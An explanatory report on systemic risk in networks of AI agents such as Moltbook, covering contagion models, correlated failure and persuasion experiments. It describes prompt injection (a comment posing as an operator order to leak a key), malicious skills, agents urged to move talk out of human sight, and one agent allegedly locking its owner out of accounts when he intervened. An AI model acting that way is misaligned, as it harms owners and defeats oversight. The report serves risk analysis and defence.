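# Networks of autonomous AI agents as a source of systemic risk

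## What an agent network is and when its risks are systemic

An agent network is a set of AI agents, often with different owners, that can read and answer one another's output. The best-known one is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and humans may only watch. Two days after the launch, its home page showed 32,912 agents and 22,046 comments (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). Meta bought the site that March. Researchers still dispute how many of the accounts acted without a human directing them.

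Agents on such a network read text from strangers, and many can also send email, run programs or spend their owners' money. A message that misleads one agent might therefore spread to others, or many agents might go wrong at once, and people who have never heard of the network could suffer losses. How likely this is depends a good deal on how the agents work.

### The parts of an agent

Every agent of this kind is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot produces one answer and waits for the next question, while an agent pursues a task over many steps. Software around the model carries out whatever action the output calls for, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. Tool access is the agent's ability to act outside the conversation, for example by running code, sending messages or making a purchase. It makes deception more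 dangerous because a deceived agent can make a payment, not just give a bad answer.

The context window is the text a model processes to produce its next output. It contains the agent's standing instructions, the owner's requests and whatever the agent has just fetched from the web, all in a single sequence. Developers train models to obey the owner and to treat fetched text as information rather than instructions, but this training sometimes fails. Willison judged in January 2026 that the newest models had become better at refusing malicious instructions but were still "a very long way from being guaranteed safe".

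When a session ends, an agent's context window empties. Persistent memory, meaning files or records that the agent saves and rereads, carries information into later sessions. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released under another name in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and calls on a language model that usually belongs to another company. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from the university research group Bau Lab, distinguishes such agents from chatbots because they have their own files and memory and keep running even when nobody is talking to them.

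According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model's only memory is a set of plain text files in the agent's workspace. One file holds the owner's preferences and another holds lasting facts and decisions; OpenClaw loads both at the start of a session. The agent also keeps dated daily notes, and OpenClaw loads today's and yesterday's when the owner opens a fresh session. A sentence saved in one of these files can therefore enter the model's context repeatedly, long after the page it came from is gone.

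A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability. In OpenClaw a skill is a folder whose main file explains in ordinary language how to use some tool or service. Users share skills through ClawHub, a public registry. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reported that ClawHub had at least 5,705 skills within weeks of Moltbook's launch. OpenClaw's *Skills* page advises owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

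### One agent on Moltbook

To connect an agent to Moltbook, the owner sends it a link to the site's skill file. The agent follows the commands in the file, which download the skill and a few companion files to the owner's machine, and then registers. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a University of Passau study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts, found that registration takes a single request to the site's server, with no proof of identity. The agent receives a key, which works as its password, and a claim link for the owner. A copy of the skill on ClawHub's *AyliFox Agent* page recommends that the agent save the key in a credentials file and mentions the agent's memory as another option. The owner then confirms the claim by email and with a post on X.

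From this point the agent can act without being prompted. OpenClaw has a scheduler, the heartbeat, that regularly wakes the agent to work through a checklist. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with certain Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page. The Moltbook skill adds an item to the checklist. If enough time has passed since its last visit, the agent is to fetch an instruction file from Moltbook's server "and follow it", then record the time. At launch, the interval between visits was at least four hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's files and concluded that the interval changed to 30 minutes on 5 February 2026. An early study summarised by Weidener and colleagues found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts, which suggests that the agents' behaviour was less regular than the schedule.

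On each visit, the agent reads the feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops until the next heartbeat. ClawHub's automatic scanner flagged this arrangement in a review on ClawHub's *Molt Skills* page because the routine recurs, follows remote instructions and can lead to public actions that the user has not reviewed. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents follow the checklist and mostly ignore the general encouragement elsewhere in the site's files. Their upvoting data support this only weakly. After an explicit instruction to upvote appeared around 1 March, the share of comments with any upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

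By default, OpenClaw runs the heartbeat in the agent's main session, the same running conversation that the owner uses. Strangers' posts that the agent has read can then sit in the same context window as the owner's private business. In its advice on saving money, OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat carrying the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a heartbeat in an isolated session, which owners can choose. These figures give an idea of how much other text may share the context window with a stranger's post.

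Sources disagree on whether Moltbook agents retain anything between sessions. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no persistent memory, but OpenClaw's documentation and the review by Weidener and colleagues contradict this as a general statement. Zerhoudi and colleagues are partly right, because the default heartbeat does no memory upkeep and the Moltbook checklist entry calls for saving only the time of the visit. But an agent can write notes as it works. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save what is important before the software condenses the rest, and the agent could then save a Moltbook post from that conversation. According to its makers, current versions of OpenClaw are designed to record where memories came from and to bar untrusted material from automatic promotion into long-term memory. These descriptions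 do not establish what agents kept in the first weeks of Moltbook.

Agents can also communicate without a forum. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The protocol lets one company's agent find another's through a published description of its abilities and exchange structured messages with it about a task. The sender chooses the recipient, and the protocol supports identity checks. A forum post goes to whichever agents fetch the feed, remains there for later readers, and passes through a single operator's server. A manipulative message would reach more agents on the forum. The direct channel might still work better against a particular target, because the receiving agent already expects to take work from the sender and an identity check doesn't ensure that the message is honest.

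### Injection, persuasion and ordinary information

Most of what agents could learn from one another is harmless, and some is useful. Willison found a post in which an agent explained how it had gained remote control of its owner's Android phone. The post linked to a setup guide that Willison himself found helpful. If another agent learned the method from that guide, it would be an ordinary exchange of information.

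Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a comment on a travel post might include a line formatted like a notice from the agent's operator, telling the agent to paste its key into a reply. The comment gives no reason for the order, but it succeeds if the agent believes the order came from its operator.

In adversarial persuasion, one agent uses argument or social pressure to make another believe or do something its owner would reject. The target may know that another agent is addressing it. The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior*, a newsletter issue from Moltbook's first weeks, describes a post in favour of encrypted channels that would keep both the server and humans from reading what agents wrote to each other. An agent that agreed and moved its conversations out of its owner's sight would have yielded to persuasion.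 The Center adds that pranksters or human prompting may lie behind posts like this one. Software can in principle stop much prompt injection by keeping instructions separate from the material an agent reads, but it cannot stop that material from changing the agent's conclusions without making the agent useless for research, negotiation or most other work.

Some messages are hard to classify from their text alone. Suppose a post warns that a popular skill steals passwords and urges every reader to run a certain command to check for it. If the warning is true and the command is safe, the post is useful information. If the command does damage, an agent may have run it because the line looked like an order or because the argument for running it seemed sound, and the post's wording would be the same either way. Counting suspicious posts cannot show which of these happened, because the answer depends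 on the author's purpose and on how the agent processed the text.

The phrase "adversarial persuasion learned from other agents" has two meanings, which require different evidence. An agent may be persuaded by a manipulative message. For example, it reads a post that uses false urgency to promote a crypto token, then recommends the token to its owner. Or the agent may learn the manipulative technique and use it on others. After reading the same post, it invents a deadline the next time it wants another agent to agree to something, even something unrelated to tokens. An agent could learn the technique even if it rejected the token.

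Researchers can detect a changed recommendation fairly easily by comparing agents that read the post with agents that did not. It is harder to establish that agents learned a technique from the post. Language models are trained on human writing that includes false deadlines, so an agent may already know the trick. Researchers would need to find that exposed agents use it more often than similar agents that never saw the example. The technique is also harder to contain, because agents could keep inventing deadlines even if a filter removed every mention of the token.

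In both cases, how long the influence lasts and how far it spreads depend on where it is stored. If it is only in the context window, it lasts until the session ends or the text drops out of the window. If the agent has written it to memory, it can return in every later session until someone deletes the note. Reading a post does not change the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to text. The weights could change later if a developer trained a model on agents' conversations, and collections of these are available, including one published by Zerhoudi and colleagues. Influence in the weights would reach every agent that runs on the new model, including agents that have never visited the forum.

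### From local failure to systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that local failures, such as an agent leaking its owner's password, spread or coincide so that they harm a whole system and people outside it. Size alone does not make a risk systemic, because ten thousand unrelated mishaps spread over a year may do a great deal of damage in total and still leave everyone else able to carry on. Economists who study banking similarly distinguish the failure of a bank from the failure of the banking system. The EU's AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for risks from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models.

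One route to systemic harm is contagion, in which agents that take up a message pass it on to others. Its speed and extent depend on the reproduction number, the average number of additional agents that take up the message from one affected agent. If this number is above one, the spread can grow by itself. Moltbook's design makes contagion possible, since the same agents both read and write, and do so on a timer, but this does not establish whether messages actually spread this way.

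Agents can fail together without exchanging messages if they share a model, a service or an input. Suppose a thousand agents each fail on one day in a hundred. If their failures are independent, about ten fail on a typical day and the rest can cover for them. If they all run on one model with a flaw that the news triggers on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten failures a day, but all thousand agents fail on the same day. Willison reproduces a small, harmless case from Moltbook. An agent reported that its output went wrong whenever it tried to explain the copy protection of an old games console, and that the fault seemed to affect only agents on Claude Opus 4.5. Willison thought the developer's content filter was the cause. If so, every agent on that model would have trouble with the same question, whether or not it had read the post. It is unclear how many of Moltbook's agents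 share a model. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of profiles named a model, and 89.0% of those named Claude.

The remaining route is dependence on shared infrastructure. This overlaps with correlated failure, since a shared service can make many agents fail together, but it needs separate treatment because someone controls the service. During Moltbook's launch week, Willison warned that if the site's owner turned dishonest or an intruder took over the server, every agent scheduled to fetch the site's instruction file would get altered instructions at its next visit. ClawHub carries a similar risk, because one malicious skill could reach everyone who installs it. *ClawdPwned*, a paper on harmful instructions in the registry, lists stolen card numbers and hidden malware among the possible results. Shared infrastructure also makes damage easier to repair, because a correction to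 one file reaches every agent that fetches it.

The Passau study gives some idea of how much a central file can affect agents' behaviour. Around 1 March 2026, Moltbook redesigned its instruction file and added a rule against posting merely because time had passed. Posts fell 48%, from 33,868 a day to 17,616, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop directly to the new rule. The data are too limited to support that firmly, because they cover only four days after the change and the high starting figure followed a surge in late February. Before the surge, the site had received about 12,000 posts a day, so part of the fall may have been the surge ending. Still, the change to the file probably did shift the behaviour of many agents within days, without any agent having to convince another.

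An observer who saw only the posts could have read that shift as a change of mood spreading from agent to agent. All three routes can make many agents change their behaviour at about the same time. In contagion, each agent should change after reading something from an agent that had already changed. A common flaw produces no such order, and if the cause is an edit to a shared file, the change in behaviour should coincide with the date of the edit.

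Systemic harm by contagion takes four steps, and a study or an incident may document some of them without the others:

- **Exposure.** An agent reads the message. Public posts are poor evidence of this, because an agent that reads without replying leaves no trace on the page.
- **Uptake.** The agent's stated position or its actions change as a result of reading. The comparison has to be with what the agent would have done anyway, since two agents on the same model may write the same thing independently.
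- **Onward transmission.** The affected agent passes the message on and further agents take it up. A repost that changes nothing in its readers does not qualify.
- **Harm outside the network.** Someone loses money, data, access or safety. Strange conversation among agents, however widespread, falls short of this.

Correlated failures and failures of shared infrastructure can affect many agents without spreading from one to the next. Anyone who claims that either poses a systemic risk still has to identify the common cause, how it changes the agents, and how people outside the network are harmed.

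One of the more alarming stories from the launch is a poor example of systemic risk by these criteria. The Center for AI Safety reports that an agent with the goal "save the environment" began to spam other agents with ecological advice, and that when its owner intervened, it allegedly locked him out of his accounts until he unplugged the machine. A reader commenting on the newsletter asked whether there was convincing evidence of the lockout. If it happened, it was a serious failure of one agent pursuing the goal its owner had set, and the network played almost no part in it. Other agents may well have seen the advice, but the account gives no sign that any of them adopted it or passed it on.

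## Theoretical models of how harm spreads among agents

### The branching model

In the simplest model of contagion, whether a manipulative message spreads or dies out depends on its reproduction number, R. R is the number of agents that read each affected agent's message, multiplied by the probability that a reader takes the message up and passes it on. Mathematicians call the model a branching process, because each affected agent starts a branch that may split again or end.

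Suppose each message has 50 readers and 1% of them adopt it and pass it on. Each affected agent then affects an average of R = 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 others. Those agents affect another 0.25 on average, and so on, so the average outbreak involves 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 agents, including the first. When R is below one, the average outbreak size is 1/(1 − R), which rises steeply as R approaches one, from 10 agents at R = 0.9 to 100 at R = 0.99.

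If 3% of readers take up the message, R is 1.5, and each generation is on average 1.5 times as large as the one before. The 24th generation then averages 1.5²⁴, or about 16,800 agents. Reaching it takes 12 hours at 30 minutes per generation, OpenClaw's default heartbeat interval, and four days at the four-hour interval that Moltbook's instructions set at launch. Less frequent visits give people more time to notice the problem, but they do not change R.

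A real forum would fall short of this figure because growth slows once many readers have already taken up the message. The generations up to the 24th total about 50,500 agents, more than Moltbook's home page showed two days after launch.

Outcomes also vary widely around the average. If readers respond independently, the number of agents each affected agent converts roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events. An outbreak dies out only if every branch from the first agent does, so its probability of dying out, q, satisfies q = e^(R(q − 1)). For an R of 1.5, q is about 0.42. More than half of these failed outbreaks end at the first step, when no reader takes up the original message. The outbreaks that survive average about 29,000 agents in the 24th generation, again ignoring saturation. An observer who sees several manipulative posts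 die out therefore cannot safely conclude that R is below one.

Transmission may be much less even than this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a simulation in which harmful content passed between agents and through their memories. Among agents affected in the first 30 time steps, 43% affected no other agents, while the top 20% accounted for 62% of the spread. Uneven transmission makes an outbreak more likely to die out. If R stays at 1.5 but transmission follows a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion parameter of 0.5, about 77% of outbreaks die out before growing large. The rest grow larger on average than they would with even transmission.

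R also depends on how long an agent stays affected. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that pass on harmful material until they correct themselves or someone isolates or resets them. R is the number of handovers during that period multiplied by the probability that a recipient adopts the material. Persistent memory could therefore push R above the threshold of 1. If each visit reaches 50 new readers and 1% of them adopt the message, R is 0.5 for an agent that forgets the message after one visit and 1.5 for one that repeats it on three visits.

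Wu and colleagues treat the first failure separately from its spread. If one decision in a million goes wrong spontaneously, a network that makes a million independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one such failure. The rarity of first failures therefore does little to protect a large network if R is above one.

Average uptake can give the wrong R when agents differ. Suppose half the agents never take up a message and the other half take it up 4% of the time. If each message has 50 readers, drawn equally from both halves, R is 1. If the susceptible agents read only one another, R among them is 2, although average uptake across the network is still 2%. Wu and colleagues handle such cases with a matrix that gives the expected spread from each type of agent to each other type. R is then the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the number of affected agents eventually grows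 per generation.

*Contagion Networks* (2026) applies a similar calculation to the spread of evaluators' preferences between agents. The average influence of one agent on another was between 0.14 and 0.30, but the combined figure for three fully connected agents was 1.39, above the threshold of 1. Each agent is influenced by two others, and two influences of 0.30 add up to only 0.60, so the combined figure must also include something else, perhaps how much each agent keeps its own earlier preference. Evaluators that decided by coin flip produced an average influence of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for real evaluators. The result illustrates why the whole network matters, but it is weak evidence that real agents would pass the threshold.

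### One contact or several

The branching model describes simple contagion, in which a single contact can be enough to affect an agent. Prompt injection probably works this way, since an agent that mistakes a line of text for its operator's order can act on it after one reading. In complex contagion, an agent changes only after several contacts reinforce one another. Persuasion may work this way if agents give weight to how many others agree.

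Whether a message needs one contact or two to spread matters most at the start of an outbreak. Suppose an agent reads 20 randomly chosen posts and one post in a thousand carries the message. The agent has a 2% chance of seeing the message at least once, but only about a 0.02% chance of seeing it at least twice. If one post in ten carries it, the chances rise to 88% and 61%. A message that needs two contacts therefore has great difficulty getting started but may spread quickly once it is common.

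In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how an agent's probability of accepting a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston rose with the number of its ten peers who endorsed it. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising sharply around a threshold. For a plausible forecast, the threshold was 3 peers if they were experts and 9.4 if they were unreliable.

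The researchers then put 30 agents on simulated networks. Near the tipping point, the claim reached 67% of agents on average when linked agents tended to have neighbours in common, and 43% when links were mostly random. Overlapping neighbourhoods help complex contagion because an agent hears the same claim from several neighbours. Once the whole group believed a claim, the agents kept believing it after the researchers removed the permanent believers who had started it. If this holds on a real forum, deleting the original posts would not undo a belief that the whole group already held.

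These results call for caution because Banerjee and Moghaddas used two small models, and the agents gave one-word answers without acting on them. The standard prompt also told the agent that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, which nearly builds the threshold into the experiment. With other prompts, credulous agents accepted a claim after one endorsement, as in simple contagion, and hardened agents never accepted it. The same model can thus show either kind of contagion, or none, depending on its owner's instructions.

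Requiring endorsements from several contacts protects an agent only if those contacts are independent. Moltbook does not check identities at registration, so one person might supply all the endorsements from different accounts. An agent that simply counted accounts would then reach its threshold on its first visit.

### Failing together without a message

In the earlier example of 1,000 agents that each fail on one day in a hundred, correlation leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes the worst days far worse. If the agents fail independently, 30 or more will fail on the same day less than once in 10,000 years. If they always fail together, all 1,000 will fail on three or four days a year. An operator with enough spare capacity to cover 30 failures would be safe if the failures were independent, but would be overwhelmed if the agents all failed together.

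Real agents probably lie in between. The table includes a case in which any two agents' failures have a correlation of 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average.

| Relation between failures | Average per day | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
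| Correlation of 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| All together | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

The last column comes from the formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.1, a million agents give no more diversification than ten independent ones.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for financial institutions. The two Federal Reserve economists treat a shared model as a common exposure, which sets a minimum for the average loss in the worst cases, no matter how many agents an institution adds. They also derive a threshold for contagion that depends on how the agents rely on one another. Dividing the agents into separate groups or using different models affects this threshold, but in their analysis only preventing the failure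 or removing the common exposure changes the minimum loss.

### AI-managed wealth and the 2010 flash crash

A simulation of AI-managed investments shows how such correlation could cause harm without any agent persuading another. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models a market in which each client's agent forms a view of 20 large American stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents affect one another through prices.

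Kohli, an independent researcher, estimates that the views of all these agents together vary like those of about two independent investors. The calculation uses a concentration index of 0.66, which is the sum of the squared market shares of chatbot providers in September 2026, when the largest had 80.5% of usage. It assumes that 48% of the variation in models' views is common to all providers and that 40% of the variation in clients' views is personal. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.49 between two clients' views, and the equivalent number of independent investors is the inverse of that correlation, or about 2. If countless small providers shared the market instead, the number would rise only to 3.5.

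In the simulation, this lack of diversity mostly moved money between stocks instead of making the whole market fall, because an agent that prefers one stock usually sells another to buy it. Market-wide selling came from automatic safety rules. Half the agents reduced their holdings when volatility rose, and 30% halved theirs after a client had lost more than 15%. These sales lowered prices and raised volatility, which triggered more sales.

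When agents managed 5% of the market, they caused a fall of at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. At 15%, the fall was at least 2.16%. These losses were 1.5 to 1.9 times those in a version of the model where an automated adviser with the same views reviewed each client once a month, though the estimate is imprecise (1.82 ± 0.79 at the 5% share). Splitting the market among ten equal providers made almost no difference. Varying the safety rules, spreading trades over several days and capping how much the agents could trade during a rush reduced the losses by 63%.

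Provider diversity reduced the damage when only one provider's agents received false information. An error at a provider serving 80% of the agents lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for an error at one of ten equal providers. When the error reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of the providers' market shares. By analogy, a variety of models on an agent forum would limit the damage from a flaw in one model but do little against a corrupted instruction file that all the agents follow.

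Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. There is not yet enough data on real agents' trades to test the results. The market shares describe chatbot use, which may be a poor guide to the use of investment services. The simulation also leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' sales and soften or worsen their effect. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents with 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, but in a replay of 2008 they made the final low 1.5 points shallower.

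*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) provides some supporting evidence from simulated markets that use actual language models. It too concludes that adding models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlated failures. The paper's theory predicts that the risk persists as the number of agents grows, but the experiments did not test this.

The 2010 flash crash is the usual historical analogy. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with nearly eight times the trading volume of the same period a day earlier. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* presents the crash as the result of algorithms with similar rules acting in unison. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) is more careful, noting that later studies found that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but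 contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The crash shows that automated systems can react to one another faster than people can intervene. It offers little evidence about persuasion, since the algorithms responded to prices and orders.

### Two taxonomies of multi-agent risk

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals may come into conflict. Agents may also collude where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high. Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquiring goals or abilities that its members lack), and weaknesses in multi-agent security. Contagion and shared models fall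 mainly under network effects, and the flash crash falls under destabilising dynamics.

The branching model leaves out agents' goals. An agent that spreads a false claim may be doing exactly what its owner intends, so making agents more obedient to their owners would not stop it. Such an agent may also try another message if the first one fails, so whether other agents accept the claim depends on how the sender adapts.

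Hammond and colleagues also question whether a message stays intact after many rewrites. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. Its accuracy on factual questions about the articles fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. In the branching model, every copy is equally effective, but an agent that rewrites a manipulative post may drop the link or command that makes it harmful. Rewriting could also introduce errors.

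In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) focus on harm to large parts of society. They describe 17 risks in seven groups: communication, start-up, long-run behaviour, exit, coalition-building, shared resources and growing complexity. They acknowledge a large overlap with the work of Hammond and colleagues. Their main addition is to consider when risks arise. Some arise from a system's first decisions, others only after long interaction, and one when agents leave and the system stops working without them.

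Darius and colleagues describe a welfare scenario in which harm could spread without a manipulator. One government agent wrongly marks a benefit claimant as high-risk, and other departments' agents receive the label and examine the claimant more closely. The extra checks generate more records of suspicion, which the agents treat as evidence that the label was right. This resembles complex contagion with false independence, since several sources seem to agree but all depend on the same mistake. Darius and colleagues extrapolate the scenario from real automated systems, including the Dutch welfare system SyRI. They do not estimate how likely it is, and neither taxonomy gives probabilities for its risks.

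### Measuring the parameters

The 50 readers and the uptake rates of 1% and 3% in the branching example are invented, yet the outbreak fades at the lower rate and grows at the higher one. An alarming forecast from such a model is therefore only as reliable as its inputs. The model is still useful because it shows what researchers need to measure.

The number of readers is in principle the easiest to obtain, because a forum's operator could record which posts its server sends to which agents. Measuring uptake requires a comparison with unexposed agents and may take a large sample. With 50 readers, R exceeds one when the uptake rate is above 2%. If 20 agents are tested and none takes up the message, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 2%, researchers would need to test about 150 agents and find that none took up the message.

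Experiments have begun to measure uptake, but one agent's response to one message is not enough to estimate R. Researchers must also follow the message through several agents and record how long each continues to pass it on. Wu and colleagues say that measuring contact rates, recovery rates and the potential for longer chains requires experiments on whole groups of monitored agents. Such trials need to distinguish early spread from late spread, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* does, because R falls when few unaffected agents remain. They also need to run long enough to show whether an outbreak will die out or saturate the population. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models the spread of harmful skills among coding agents, notes that five rounds can be too few.

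To measure correlated failure, researchers could give the same inputs to agents built on different models and record which ones fail together. They would also need to know how many agents use each model, but few Moltbook profiles show which model an agent uses. In finance, agents' combined trades may be more informative than model providers' market shares. Kohli built an index from these trades, public prices and an estimate of how trades move prices. In simulated markets held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in later severe losses, while provider concentration explained none. The index has not been tested in a real market.

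Better averages would not show whether readers respond independently. The 42% chance of dying out assumes that they do, but agents on the same model may respond alike. Suppose 3% of messages convince every reader and the other 97% convince none. Average uptake is still 3%, but 97% of messages die out immediately. Each of the others has an R of 50 and could in theory reach 125,000 agents in the third generation, or 90 minutes at half-hour intervals. To detect this pattern, researchers would have to test many different messages on many agents that share a model, and report how results vary between messages as well as the average.

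## Experiments on how agents persuade one another

Researchers usually test whether one agent's message persuades another by asking the second agent a question, showing it the message and asking again. The experiments so far range from pairs of agents to simulated networks of 42. They mostly record agents' answers, which may differ from what the agents would do.

### One agent persuading another

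In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models try to persuade one another in pairs. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Five are reasoning models, which write out their working, called thinking, before they answer. Three of these can also run with thinking switched off, so the researchers compared ten versions in all.

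The factual task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style test in subjects such as law and medicine. Zhao and colleagues kept only questions that the target had already answered correctly. They gave the persuader a wrong answer, told it to assume the answer was true and argue for it, and then asked the target again. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which the target switched to that wrong answer. In a second task, the persuader tried to move the target one step on a debatable claim, for example from support to neutral.

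When targets could read a reasoning model's thinking as well as its message, the persuasion rate on factual questions rose by 21 percentage points on average. When targets did their own thinking before answering, the rate was 3.4 points lower if they saw only the persuader's message and 10.4 points lower if they also saw its thinking. Weaker models were easier to persuade, but a stronger persuader had little advantage over a weaker one. Opinions were easier to shift than factual answers.

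Thinking protected opinions less consistently. When Qwen2.5-7B was the persuader, Hunyuan-7B moved 87% of the way to the persuader's position on a five-point scale without thinking, and 53% with thinking. Against three other persuaders, thinking reduced the movement by at most four percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues investigated why visible thinking persuades by replacing it with other text. In this test, Hunyuan-7B was the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B was the target.

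| Text added to the persuader's message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding added 16 points, compared with 19.5 for real thinking. Its effect grew with length, from 47.0% at 20 tokens to 67.8% at 1,000. A single sentence stating the conclusion, surrounded by padding, reached about 73%. Content still mattered, since thinking taken from Gemini 2.5 Flash made the message less persuasive than no thinking. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Gemini's thinking may have included doubts about the wrong answer it had to defend.

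The padding test used one pair of small models, although longer messages tended to persuade several other models as well. An agent on a forum such as Moltbook could exploit this weakness without exposing its thinking, by writing a long post that states its conclusion plainly.

### Chains of agents

Zhao and colleagues also tested chains in which one agent persuades a second, which then tries to persuade a third. On factual questions, adding the intermediate agent often weakened the effect. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan directly in 54.2% of cases, but in only 19.6% when the argument went through Llama 3. The researchers suggest that the intermediate agent could not reconstruct the reasoning well enough to convince the last one.

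Persuasion sometimes worked better through intermediaries. In one set of chains that started with Llama 3 and ended with DeepSeek-R1, the persuasion rate was 10.9% with no intermediary, 23.5% with one, 31.7% with two and 21.2% with three. Zhao and colleagues think an intermediary may restate the argument in a style that suits the target. But the intermediaries were different models, so some of the increase may be due to which model addressed the target. Reversing the order of the two intermediaries lowered the rate from 31.7% to 22.2%.

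These chains show how well an argument can survive retelling, but they cannot be used to estimate a reproduction number, because the experiment instructed each intermediary to persuade the next agent. On a real network, an agent that accepts a claim may never repeat it.

### A prompt that detects bad arguments

Zhao and colleagues tested a defence, argument detection, that adds instructions to the target's prompt. Before answering, the target had to identify misleading or irrelevant statements in the message, explain why they should not affect its reasoning, and decide from facts and its own knowledge. This lowered the persuasion rate for several target models on factual questions. The defence requires no retraining, so an owner can use it with a commercial model.

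Part of the benefit may come from letting the target reason before it answers. The ordinary prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, while the defensive prompt called for an evaluation first. In a separate test, the instruction to think step by step gave ordinary models slight protection by itself.

Every persuasive message in the factual task also supported a wrong answer, so an agent that ignored all messages would have scored perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt can block useful corrections and that a persuader may adapt to it. The advice to rely on one's own knowledge is less useful for new information. An agent that reads a warning about a skill published yesterday has no stored knowledge of it and would have to check the warning with a source it already trusts.

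### Persuasion by several peers

*The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that gave agents explicit beliefs in a "belief box", a list of statements in the agent's prompt, each with a strength from 1 to 5. The prompt also set the agent's open-mindedness on a five-step scale. The agents ran on Llama 3.3, Phi-4 or GPT-4o mini and debated 100 MMLU questions and 46 cases from professional ethics.

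More open-minded agents changed their beliefs more often, whether the opposing argument supported the view that human annotators had favoured or the one they had rejected. Models responded very differently to the same instruction, and GPT-4o mini rarely changed its position at the two lowest open-mindedness settings. Persuaders did better when their belief box contained the claim they were defending, and better still when the belief was strong.

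Bilgin and colleagues then set one agent against a group of three that shared a different belief. All the agents had the highest open-mindedness setting, and each debate lasted four rounds. On MMLU, three opponents convinced fewer agents than one did. The share of agents that gave up a correct answer fell from 18.4% to 15.0% for Llama 3.3 (not statistically significant), from 18.0% to 15.4% for Phi-4 and from 3.2% to 0.6% for GPT-4o mini.

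The ethics cases gave mixed results. For Phi-4, the share rose from 35% with one opponent to 47% with four, after a dip at two. For Llama, it fell from 15% to 8%, and GPT-4o mini almost never changed its mind. Bilgin and colleagues count their peer-pressure hypothesis as supported because group size affected the outcome, but the data give much less support to the stronger claim that larger groups are more persuasive.

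The number of peers endorsing a claim had a clearer effect in Banerjee and Moghaddas's October 2026 weather-forecast experiment, where acceptance rose with that number. Their agents saw only how many peers had accepted the claim, while those of Bilgin and colleagues read and answered arguments. The standard prompt in the forecast experiment also favoured agreement with trusted peers, whereas agents instructed to be open-minded need not give weight to the number of peers. Three opponents running on the same model may also have added few arguments that one had not already made.

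Banerjee and Moghaddas identify three factors that govern acceptance:

- **Plausibility.** On the model Mistral-7B, about two peers had to endorse a forecast of 22°C for Boston before acceptance became more likely than refusal. A forecast of 35°C needed about five, and 45°C nearly ten.
- **The source's reliability.** Telling Mistral that the same source had a good or bad record changed the number of endorsements needed by up to 8.9.
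- **The agent's disposition.** Telling an agent how far to trust its own knowledge over its peers had much the same effect as giving it a credulous or hardened personality.

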